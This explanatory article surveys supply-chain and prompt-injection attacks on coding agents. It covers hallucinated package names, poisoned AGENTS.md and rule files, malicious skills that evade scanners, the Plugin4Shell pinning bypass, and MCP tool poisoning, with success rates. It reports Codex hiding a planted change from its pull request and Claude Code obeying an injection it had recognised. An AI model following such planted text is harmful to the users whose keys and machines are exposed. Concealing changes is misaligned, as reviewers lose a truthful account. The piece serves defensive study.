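The source may not always have been llms.txt. In Linehan's logs, few of these files received any requests, though Claude Code did fetch some. A command in llms.txt may also appear elsewhere, as Clerk's did on a regular documentation page.

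Laboratory tests provide some support for Hertz's explanation. 三村 reports that the researchers tried five configurations of leading models with two command-line agents. In some tests, the task mentioned only a vendor's name, and agents found the official documentation themselves and installed an unregistered package from it. This shows that agents can install such packages without being pointed to the documentation, but without a success rate we can't tell how often they do.

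The study therefore shows that coding agents inside large companies install packages whose names were unregistered until recently. It is weaker evidence that llms.txt led them to those packages. Settling that would require the agents' session logs, or a publisher's server log with a request for the file shortly before an install. If the agents instead found the commands on ordinary pages, a company that cleaned up only its llms.txt would leave most of the risk in place.

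### Names that models invent

Models also make up package names, and registering names they are likely to invent is called slopsquatting. In an early test, Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, which repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, an error for huggingface[cli]. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Aikido's *Slopsquatting* adds that Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the README of a public project.

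The best-known measurement of how often models recommend nonexistent packages comes from a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, in which researchers had models write 576,000 code samples. RoboRhythms' *How I Stopped My AI Coding Agent From Installing Slopsquatted Malware* reports that 19.7% of the package names the models recommended did not exist. People sometimes misquote this figure as a share of code samples. When the researchers repeated their prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker could therefore run the same prompts, collect the names that recur and register them in advance.

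The models in that study are long out of date, so its 19.7% is a poor guide to how often a current agent invents a name. But invented names can outlast the models that produced them. In January 2026 Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a previously unpublished package name that blends two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces how the name reached 237 repositories on GitHub (the match with Pandex's 237 is a coincidence). A model had made it up, and people copied, forked and translated the skill files that contained it without checking that the package existed. Eriksen's empty package soon received downloads from agents following those files.

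By then, the invented name was in the documentation, which made it harder to catch. A developer who doubts a name that a model has just made up can look in the vendor's documentation and find that it isn't there, but the same check appears to confirm a name that came from the documentation. In Clerk's case, the name was even correct as the name of a command, so a cautious reader would have needed to check who owned the package of that name in the registry.

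On the other hand, documented names are easier to fix than invented ones. A company can search its own pages for install commands and register any unregistered names it finds, as Eriksen did for other people's projects. Nobody can register every name a model might invent, although the repetition in the USENIX study suggests that registering the most common ones would help.

### Error messages that lead an agent on

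Checking that a package exists and has the right owner does not protect against a hostile owner. In a demonstration that TechRadar covered in July 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, used a project with no malicious code in it to get Claude Code to open a connection for an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, writes that the agent ran the attack while trying to fix an error.

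Falcon Internet, a hosting company, explains how the attack works. The project's README has ordinary setup instructions, and its package installs without trouble. The package then fails with a believable error, such as a missing configuration file, and the agent runs the project's initialisation script to fix it. The script looks up a DNS text record, a short piece of text that a domain's owner can publish and change at any time. It uses that text to fetch and run the attack code, which gives the attacker a command line on the developer's computer.

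A scanner that examined the project would find only a script that looks up a record, and the agent had no suspicious instruction to refuse. According to 0DIN, Claude Code was trying to fix an error and never decided to open a shell.

0DIN wrote both the error and the script for this demonstration. But agents often deal with failed setups, and the usual fix is to run the command in the error message. The message comes from the package's publisher and enters the agent's context after the agent has decided to use the package. A developer asked to approve the command would see a routine setup step.

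### Packages that carry text for AI tools

Other packages contain text written for AI tools. In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript. The install script looked for AI command-line tools on the developer's machine, including Claude Code, and gave them a prompt to search for files that might hold cryptocurrency wallets or keys. The malware used whatever agent was already installed, with the access the developer had given it, so the attack could work even if no agent had chosen the package.

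Attackers can also bypass the model and target the harness. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) describes three malicious npm packages from May 2026. Each contained a program and a Claude Code settings file that registered the program to run at the start of every session. The program ran once during installation, and again whenever Claude Code opened the project. The harness acts on such a file directly, so even a model that could spot every planted instruction would have no opportunity to stop the program.

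Asking an agent to inspect a package before using it is not safe either. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that text planted in an outside library could make an agent run an attacker's commands while it was checking that library for security problems. A package can also continue to cause harm after installation by writing its own instruction file for the agent to load, as NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* showed with Codex.

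## Instruction files inside a project

NVIDIA's test package wrote an AGENTS.md file, which Codex and several other agents use for instructions. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor have theirs.

A good instruction file contains facts that an agent would otherwise get wrong. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, gives an example in its guide *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026). Most Go programmers would build a program with `go build`, but the instruction file for Kubo, a project written in Go, specifies `make build`, which adds settings the program needs.

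The files are common in projects that use agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 GitHub projects to which coding agents had submitted pull requests. In the more popular half, 66.2% had at least one instruction file, compared with 50.2% in the other half. The share across all of GitHub is probably much lower. Of the AGENTS.md files, 87.1% contain commands for building, running or installing the project, so an agent that follows one will usually run commands.

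### How a harness loads them

Claude Code loads its files at the start of a session, from the most general to the most specific. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the order is:

1. a company-wide file, if the IT department has installed one
2. the user's personal file, which applies to all their projects
3. the CLAUDE.md in every folder from the top of the disk down to the current one, each followed by a CLAUDE.local.md if the user keeps private notes there

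Files in subfolders load later, when the agent reads something in that subfolder. In the web shop from the earlier example, a CLAUDE.md in the payments folder would enter the context only when the agent opened the payment code. Claude Code joins all these files, and none replaces another. Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, which can import more, up to four levels deep.

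Codex reads its AGENTS.md files before doing any work. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for this and adds that Codex checks the current folder if it can't find the top of a project. Kearns writes that, under the official rule for conflicts, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over other files, and the user's explicit instructions override every file. But Codex gives both the files and the user's instructions the user role, so the model has to work out from the text which to follow. Kearns also warns that agents differ in how they find and combine nested files.

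Until recently, Claude Code read AGENTS.md only if a CLAUDE.md imported it. *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026) quotes the 18 September 2026 announcement that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md. Claude Code could now also follow instructions that developers had written for other agents.

Whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md files can depend on a privacy setting. In *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, Szypowicz (2026) put a code word in an AGENTS.md file in an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude Code for the word. Reading the file depended on a switch that Claude Code fetches from a server. With telemetry (automatic usage reporting) off, Claude Code skipped the file without a warning. Two developers with the same project and the same version of Claude Code could therefore have different instructions in the context without knowing it.

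### What the user agrees to

Claude Code can ask users whether they trust a new folder. The Hacker News (2026) links this question to configuration files, such as those that hold Claude Code's settings and list its tool servers, and reports that an ordinary README does not trigger it. The question covers the whole folder. A user who answers yes may not have read the instruction file, and someone may change that file later.

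The first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, Claude Code shows a separate dialog that lists the files and asks for approval. Anthropic says the dialog is meant to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. The same reasoning would apply to the CLAUDE.md itself, which other people can also commit, but the dialog covers only outside imports.

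### Why agents follow them

Unlike a fetched page, an instruction file is in context from the start of every session. Claude Code loads the file itself rather than a summary, omitting only comments meant for human maintainers. The harness presents the text as the project's own guidance, and NVIDIA notes that agents treat it as trusted context by design.

Agents follow these files closely. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv are the ones that need it, but agents also used such tools more often on the same tasks when the file was present.

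Agents do not always follow instruction files. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call, for anything Claude must never do. Inconsistent obedience favours attackers, who may need the agent to obey only once, while a team that writes "never push to the main branch" needs it to obey every time.

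### A dependency that writes the file

Few people may notice when a contributor proposes a change to an instruction file. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical file had a single recorded author. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a dependency wrote the file while Codex was working, so no maintainer had to approve the change.

A developer asked Codex to change the greeting in a small Go program, which used a library that NVIDIA's security testers had written. During the build, the library's code checked for a setting found in Codex's environment, so that it would do nothing on an ordinary computer. It then wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request and keep quiet about the change. Codex added the delay and, in a code comment, asked AI summarisers not to mention it. The pull request summary left it out. Codex did not change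 the greeting, which a developer would probably notice.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI concluded on 19 August that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the library could already run code. But the planted file also gave the attacker a reassuring description of the change, written by the agent in its pull request. The agent had no internet access in this test, but the pull request would still leave the isolated environment. If the library had edited the program directly, the attacker would have needed another way to explain the change.

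### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an instruction file that someone appeared to have planted as a real attack. According to *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was running in the Downloads folder, and the instruction to install the package was in an AGENTS.md file there. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes the file as a long document that resembled engineering guidelines, with the attack in one section near the end.

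The file contained instructions for Codex to add a tool server to its settings, and starting that server would install the package named in the file. Those settings apply to the whole machine, so the change would have affected later Codex sessions in every folder. The file also included an instruction to start a second session without approval prompts or a sandbox.

Forever Security could not establish how the file got there. It suspects a web page, because a page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose the file's name and contents. It built a page to demonstrate this. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking, though they show a notification, while Brave asks first. These tests show that the method works, but not that anyone used it against this customer.

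David says the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation. The attack might not have worked properly on the machine where Forever Security found it.

In Forever Security's tests, the planted file got Codex to run the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the company ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. For Claude Code, the company wrote its own CLAUDE.md, which tried to redirect the agent's traffic to a server the company controlled. This leaked a login token in about half of the tests. The two rates come from different files with different goals, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two agents.

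The company's exposure figures need more caution. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. But the summary at the top of the same post makes a much weaker claim, that half of the companies had employees running these assistants. Each customer is also a company, so one employee might be enough for it to count. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers.

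But the danger may extend beyond sessions started in Downloads. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from every folder above the current one. If a developer unpacked a project inside Downloads and worked there, a CLAUDE.md in Downloads would load too, even if the project's own files were clean. A trust prompt would help little, because most people would trust a folder they had just created.

An agent harness could decline to load instruction files from the Downloads folder, or show the user any file it had not loaded before. Forever Security therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed. Code editors have had a similar problem. Google Cloud described a malicious task file, linked to a known threat actor, that Visual Studio Code processes when someone opens the project folder.

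### Rule files that swap one package for another

Users also add hostile instruction files themselves, because writing a good file takes effort and people download ready-made ones from public collections instead. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if an attacker adds a passage to such a file telling the agent to replace a popular package with the attacker's copy. For example, the agent would import numpy_hl instead of numpy, a widely used Python package for numerical work. The copy behaves like the original but contains hidden code.

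They automated the search for effective wording. A language model criticised a draft, proposed a strategy and wrote three new versions. A model acting as a coding agent then tried each version on ten sample tasks. Each version's score was the share of tasks in which the attacker's package name appeared often enough anywhere in the agent's work. The search kept the five best versions and ran for 20 rounds. An attacker can run it without access to the victim's agent.

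Wang and colleagues report two success rates. The import rate covers tasks in which the agent would normally import the real package, and gives the share in which it imported the attacker's copy instead. The stricter execution rate covers tasks in which the agent's normal code also runs, and gives the share in which the attacked code ran and triggered the hidden code. The table gives averages over five packages. In the first row, the search for wording used the same agent and model as the victim. In the other rows, it used a different agent and model.

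| Agent and model | Import rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, average of five open models | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor with automatic model choice | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |

These rates are high, but the test conditions helped the attacker. The testers switched off every manual confirmation, and the agents mostly wrote short programs from scratch. The import rate fell to 18.6% on 43 tasks that involved restructuring existing projects, which is closer to a coding agent's everyday work. Wang and colleagues think the planted passage has less influence when there is more code around it. Their numpy figures are less certain than the rest, because the paper gives import rates of both 81.82% and 24.68% for what appears to be the same setup. Newer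 models have since replaced Sonnet 4.6.

In the Claude Code logs, the attack succeeded in 27 of 87 numpy tasks. In 33 more, the agent wrote code that imported the attacker's package, then went back to numpy because the package wasn't installed. The agent therefore initially accepted the swap in 60 tasks. In 16 others it suspected an attack and refused, and in the remaining 11 it used numpy without comment. In three of the successful attacks, it recognised the passage as an injection but complied anyway, apparently because of the rule file's authority.

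Scanning the files did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues ran five detectors on 100 clean rule files and 100 poisoned copies. One detector caught none of the attacks. The most balanced detector missed 21% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 11% of the clean files. As with llms.txt, a detector can't flag a file just for containing instructions, because clean files contain them too.

### What the files are worth

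Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear evidence that instruction files help agents solve more tasks, which may make the risk harder to accept. They tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file and with no file. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, while the generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a small benefit. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

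Generated files also raised the cost of the work by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Agents followed the instructions to run more tests and read more files. Overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. Some of the extra work may have been worthwhile, since the study measured only whether the final code passed its tests, not other qualities such as security.

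Other evidence is more favourable. Kearns cites a study of 124 tasks by Lulla and colleagues, in which agents with an AGENTS.md had a 28.64% lower median running time and used 16.58% fewer output tokens. Lulla and colleagues did not fully assess whether the code was correct. Kearns also reports that when Gloaguen and colleagues removed all other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7%. This fits Arman and Molybog's finding, for descriptions of code, that extra text helps most when the agent can't get the information elsewhere.

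Instruction files also have to stay up to date. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app that Shanto and colleagues examined, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with one tool, while CLAUDE.md requires another. The researchers compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with more than one kind of instruction file, and 16.1% could lead agents to behave differently. They found no direct contradictions. Half of the pairs covered different parts of a project, where different instructions may be correct, so the 16.1% is not an error rate.

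They also found that 40.4% of the files they tracked had only one recorded change. The records include only pull requests submitted by coding agents, so they omit changes that people made themselves, and some of the pull requests were never accepted. The figures are better evidence that agents often edit these files than that the files are neglected, since agents proposed changes to 448 of them across 283 projects.

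### Loading them by default

The evidence supports short files with a few facts the agent can't work out for itself, like Kubo's build command. It gives little reason to load every instruction file in a folder, because the average gain in solved tasks is small or zero, and a hostile file can change which packages the agent installs or even the agent's settings.

A team that wrote and reviewed its own AGENTS.md has good reason to want it in every session. That reason doesn't apply to a file that came with a download or that a dependency just created. Current loading rules depend mainly on a file's name and location, and NVIDIA's planted file met both requirements.

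A safer default would be to load files the user has already seen and ask about new or changed ones. Claude Code's dialog for outside imports already does something similar. Asking would probably have exposed the file in Downloads, at least to a user who read as far as the section near the end. It would help less against a poisoned rule file that the user had chosen to install, because the user would expect the file and probably approve it.

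## Skills and plugins from public marketplaces

Skills, like ready-made rule files, are text that users often download from strangers and install on purpose. A skill teaches an agent how to do one kind of task. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Screening*, describe the usual form as a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, with optional scripts and other resources such as images. A skill for the web shop might look like this:

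```
add-payments/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/check_setup.py
  images/dashboard.png
```

Its SKILL.md would begin with a name and a description, followed by the instructions:

```
---
name: add-payments
description: Add card payments with Library X. Use for checkout pages.
---

1. Install Library X.
2. Run scripts/check_setup.py and fix any errors.
3. Compare the account settings with images/dashboard.png.
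```

The agent loads this folder in stages. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the name and description in the context, so a user can install dozens of skills without filling much of it. The full text of SKILL.md enters the context when the model matches a task to the description, or when the user invokes the skill by name. The agent loads scripts and images last, and only if the instructions call for them. It can also run a script without reading it, so that only the output enters the context.

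An attacker can exploit each stage. A broad description can lead an agent to load a skill for tasks the user never intended it for, and the instructions can present a harmful script as a routine setup check.

### Plugins and marketplaces

A plugin bundles several additions so a user can install them together. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced an open standard, backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others, for plugins that combine skills with MCP servers. One plugin could contain both the instructions for deploying a website and the tool server that deploys it. Claude Code's plugins can also include hooks. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions.

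A plugin marketplace can be little more than a catalogue file. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that each entry gives a plugin's location, often a Git repository (a project folder with its full history of changes). The plugin's author usually controls that repository, so the code can change after the marketplace has reviewed it. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default.

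Other marketplaces list individual skills. The largest source of known attacks is ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw. Some marketplaces show an automated audit beside each listing, but an audit of what an add-on can do doesn't show whether it is safe. An audit listed by OpenClaw concludes that Sage appears to be a real security plugin. A second checker on the same page lists Sage under data exfiltration because it sends data out and reads environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. On another site, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to a skill for repairing Claude Code plugins, partly because it deletes files and runs commands from other plugins' settings, which both repair tools and attackers may need to do.

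### Why prose is harder to review than code

A reviewer can work out what a program will do by reading it, but the effect of a skill also depends on how a model interprets its instructions and what else the model can access. If SKILL.md told the agent to attach the shop's configuration to a support request, the agent might send out the payment key, even though no script in the folder reads that key.

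A malicious instruction in a skill can look like part of the job. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how attackers claim that a step sets up a login when it reads passwords, or that it synchronises context when it collects files. A reviewer has to judge whether the task needs the step, which can require knowing the task well.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can direct an agent to download a second, openly malicious one. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* raises a similar concern about skills that manage a project's packages, because they can influence which packages the agent installs.

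Several scanners use language models to read a skill's instructions, so Red Hat goes too far in calling malicious prose the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. But an attacker who tests against those scanners can usually get past them.

### The scanner study

Jia and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They first ran 100 clean skills through six existing scanners and their own, ExecScan. Each scanner passed 97 to 99 of them.

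They then moved a harmful command into an image in the skill's folder, where an agent that can read images would find it. A language model rewrote SKILL.md so that looking at the image seemed like a normal step. If a scanner flagged the result, the model used the scanner's feedback in the next rewrite. One variant split the command between the image and the text. Another left gaps in the text and put the missing words in the image. For comparison, they ran SkillJect, an earlier attack that does not use images.

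| Scanner | SkillJect | Whole command in image | Command split | Gaps in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 90% | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| HSS | 0% | 87% | 20% | 33% |
| Auditor | 0% | 92% | 48% | 39% |
| SlowMist | 0% | 78% | 42% | 55% |
| Vetter | 0% | 87% | 43% | 60% |
| SkillFortify | 100% | 100% | 97% | 64% |
| ExecScan | 0% | 8% | 17% | 31% |

The figures are the attacks' success rates. Jia and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a skill that passes the scanner and is still harmful when an agent uses it, so each scanner missed at least the share shown. The lower rates for divided commands may overstate how well the scanners did, because an attack could also fail if the agent didn't put the command back together.

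Four of the six existing scanners caught every SkillJect attack, so they can work well on material they examine. But they mostly examine text and code, so attacks that used images got past them. ExecScan also reads images and simulates how an agent would use the skill. It did much better, but an attacker could still have got 31% of skills past it by exploiting gaps in its checks. Jia and colleagues designed both ExecScan and the attack it was tested against, so an attack from someone else might do better against it.

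The attacker received feedback from the scanner. Real attackers can often get it too by running a public scanner on their own computers before they publish.

False alarms matter more when scanning a whole registry. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean skills would flag about 1,500 in a collection of 150,000, probably several times the number of malicious skills there.

### How common malicious skills are

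Four studies from 2026 searched public collections for intentionally harmful skills, using different definitions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* counted skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had confirmed. For *MalSkills*, two researchers independently examined each skill that their detector had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* has a narrower category for skills that hide an attack behind a useful-looking function. It separates these from security-testing tools, which are offensive by design but don't target their user. *Technical Report* counted what it calls highly malicious skills, such as those that install malware or steal data.

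| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000, from seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934, from three marketplaces | 82 | 0.06% |
| *Technical Report* | An older copy of ClawHub | 76 | Not given |

These are minimum figures, because people checked only skills that a detector had already flagged, and sometimes only some of those. *Technical Report* leaves some flagged skills unreviewed for lack of time. It also counts a skill again if someone republished it under a new name.

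Much higher figures are in circulation, but most of them don't measure malice. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of skills. Jia and colleagues cite a study of 31,132 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. An honest author can leave a password in a skill by mistake, so both figures may include skills that aren't malicious.

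*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the registry. This implies that ClawHub then had only about 4,000 skills, few enough for a determined attacker to fill a large part of it. The risk to a user therefore depends heavily on which registry they use and when. It also depends on which skills people install, which these counts do not measure.

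Marketplace checks do not stop every attack. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that claim to have security checks. The checks may have stopped other attacks, but nobody knows how many.

### The campaigns behind the numbers

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity, which would be 85 of the 157 malicious skills. This actor used templates to produce skills that impersonated known brands. Most of the malicious skills either stole data or took control of the agent's behaviour, and they tended not to do both. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

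*MalSkillBench* found a similar concentration among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Most were familiar software supply-chain attacks delivered as skills. Trent describes one campaign, ClawHavoc, in which the skills' instructions led agents to download a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Some of the 703 did depend on the agent. After a skill called project-init had run once, every new agent session fetched and ran attacker-controlled code, even if the user never invoked the skill again. The skill did this through the harness's own hooks, much as the malicious npm packages of May 2026 did. Two other skills included a script that rewrote the prompt to give the agent a new identity and new goals. Removing such a skill from a marketplace does not undo the changes it has already made on a user's computer.

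### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

An attacker can also take over a plugin that was safe when the marketplace reviewed it. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning a plugin to the version they reviewed. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents. The catalogue records the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent should install that commit even if the author has since changed the plugin.

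On 17 September 2026 three researchers at AIR, a security company, published a way around this. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. A Git branch (a named line of development) can have a name identical to a commit's hash, and when a name could refer to either, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore create a branch with the pinned hash as its name and put different code there. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that involved a different branch name.

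The attacker needed control of the repository, for instance through a stolen account, but didn't need to compromise the marketplace. Because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically, the attack could also replace a plugin that a user had already installed. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. This check has to be in the agent, because the agent turns the pin into files.

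AIR overstates how many people the flaw exposed. It says that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in these agents was exposed, and that millions of agents were affected. But it also says a marketplace could block the branch-name trick by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users were therefore at risk only from plugins hosted elsewhere, which may be a minority. The Gemini variant did not have this limit. AIR also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although Noma Labs had disclosed the ContextCrush flaw in Context7 months earlier. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect.

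AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses differed:

- **Anthropic** fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June. Digital Matters checked the nine release notes and found no mention of the fix.
- **OpenAI** fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. AIR verified the fix on 12 August.
- **Microsoft**, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. Digital Matters found no sign of one on 27 September.
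- **Google** confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the program.

Digital Matters, citing The Hacker News, reports that none of the four had published a security advisory by 18 September and that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability databases use. Many companies use those databases to decide which updates are urgent, so a company with an old version of Claude Code could easily have missed this one.

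## Tool servers and the descriptions they send

A skill is a file on the user's disk that stays the same until something updates it. A tool server sends its text over a connection, so its operator can change the text without the user installing anything. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month, up fourfold this year.

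### One exchange, step by step

In the web shop example, the exchange with the payment company's server goes as follows:

1. The developer adds the server to the agent's settings, either as a command that starts a program on their own computer or as a web address.
2. The harness sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each tool.
3. The harness puts the definitions into the model's context, or at first only the tools' names.
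4. When the model decides that a tool would help, it asks for a call and supplies the arguments. The harness may ask the developer to approve, and then sends the server a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, usually text, which the harness adds to the context.

The server's text therefore enters the context at two points, as a definition before any call and as a result after one. A definition might look like this:

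```
{
  "name": "create_test_payment",
  "description": "Create a payment in the test account. No real money moves.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "description": "Amount in cents" }
    },
    "required": ["amount"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

The input schema lists the arguments, and an ordinary program can check that the amount is a whole number. The description has no such check, and Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP puts no limit on its length or content. The annotations are hints about how the tool behaves. For example, a client (the part of the harness that talks to a server, or loosely the whole program) might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, but ask before running a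 destructive one (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

Descriptions written in good faith can also mislead a model. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hassan, 2026) used a language model to score the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. It found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67.46% more steps and did worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter versions often worked about as reliably as the fuller ones.

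### What the specification says about trust

The Model Context Protocol specification has a binding rule that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." Its overview has a broader but weaker statement that any description of a tool's behaviour "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". Only the weaker statement covers the description field, which attackers mostly use.

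It is also unclear how a client could follow this rule. A program deciding whether to show a confirmation prompt can ignore an untrusted annotation. But a model has to read a tool's description to use the tool, and it has no reliable way to take in the facts while ignoring any instructions in it.

The overview requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but says that MCP itself cannot enforce this. The page on tools recommends that clients show which tools the model has and what arguments it is about to send. It does not ask them to show the tools' descriptions, so a user could read every prompt carefully and never see the text that led to a call.

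### Tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs named this weakness "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025, which listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those affected.

One demonstration used a fake tool for adding two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read the user's server settings and a login key, pass their contents in a spare argument, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent complied, while the user saw what looked like a simple sum.

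In that case the agent did call the poisoned tool, but an attack can work without such a call. The model's context often includes the descriptions of all connected tools at once, so one tool's description can contain a rule about others. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supposed security tool whose description requires the agent to read the user's private key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with its ordinary file tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a log of tool calls or an approval prompt would show only a trusted tool.

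The same method works across servers, in an attack researchers call shadowing. In another demonstration, the description of the addition tool contained an instruction to send every message from a separate email tool to the attacker's address. The agent obeyed even when the user had named a different recipient. Attackers can also exploit matching tool names. The specification calls for unique names only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool named `search`, and clients have to tell them apart. Willison warns that a malicious server can intercept calls meant for a trusted one.

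A client can't just ban descriptions that mention other tools, because legitimate ones do this too. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple scanner on 125 ordinary descriptions, it raised nine false alarms, six of them on descriptions that recommended a related tool.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Security researchers call this a rug pull. For example, a tool might be harmless at first, but a week later its description contains an instruction to send out the user's keys. The specification allows a server's tools to change over time. The server should then notify subscribed clients, but an attacker can omit the notice, and a notice would not reveal what the new description does.

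Two rules in the current protocol give only limited protection against changed tool descriptions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July release, clients may reuse a stored list of tools instead of requesting it again. This rule is meant to improve speed, and the server sets how long clients may reuse the list. The specification also forbids a server to vary its list from one connection to the next, which would stop it from showing reviewers a clean list and victims a poisoned one. But a malicious server can break that rule, and the list may legitimately differ between users with different permissions. Clients would do better to keep a fingerprint of each approved description and ask for approval again if the description changes. None of the 12 agent-building frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared old and new descriptions.

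### Descriptions, results and server code

Reports of "MCP attacks" often group together poisoned descriptions, poisoned results and malicious server code. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a set of safety tests, treats poisoned tools and injected results as separate attacks. These distinctions matter because a poisoned result may come from someone who has no control over the server, and malicious code works even if the model ignores every planted instruction.

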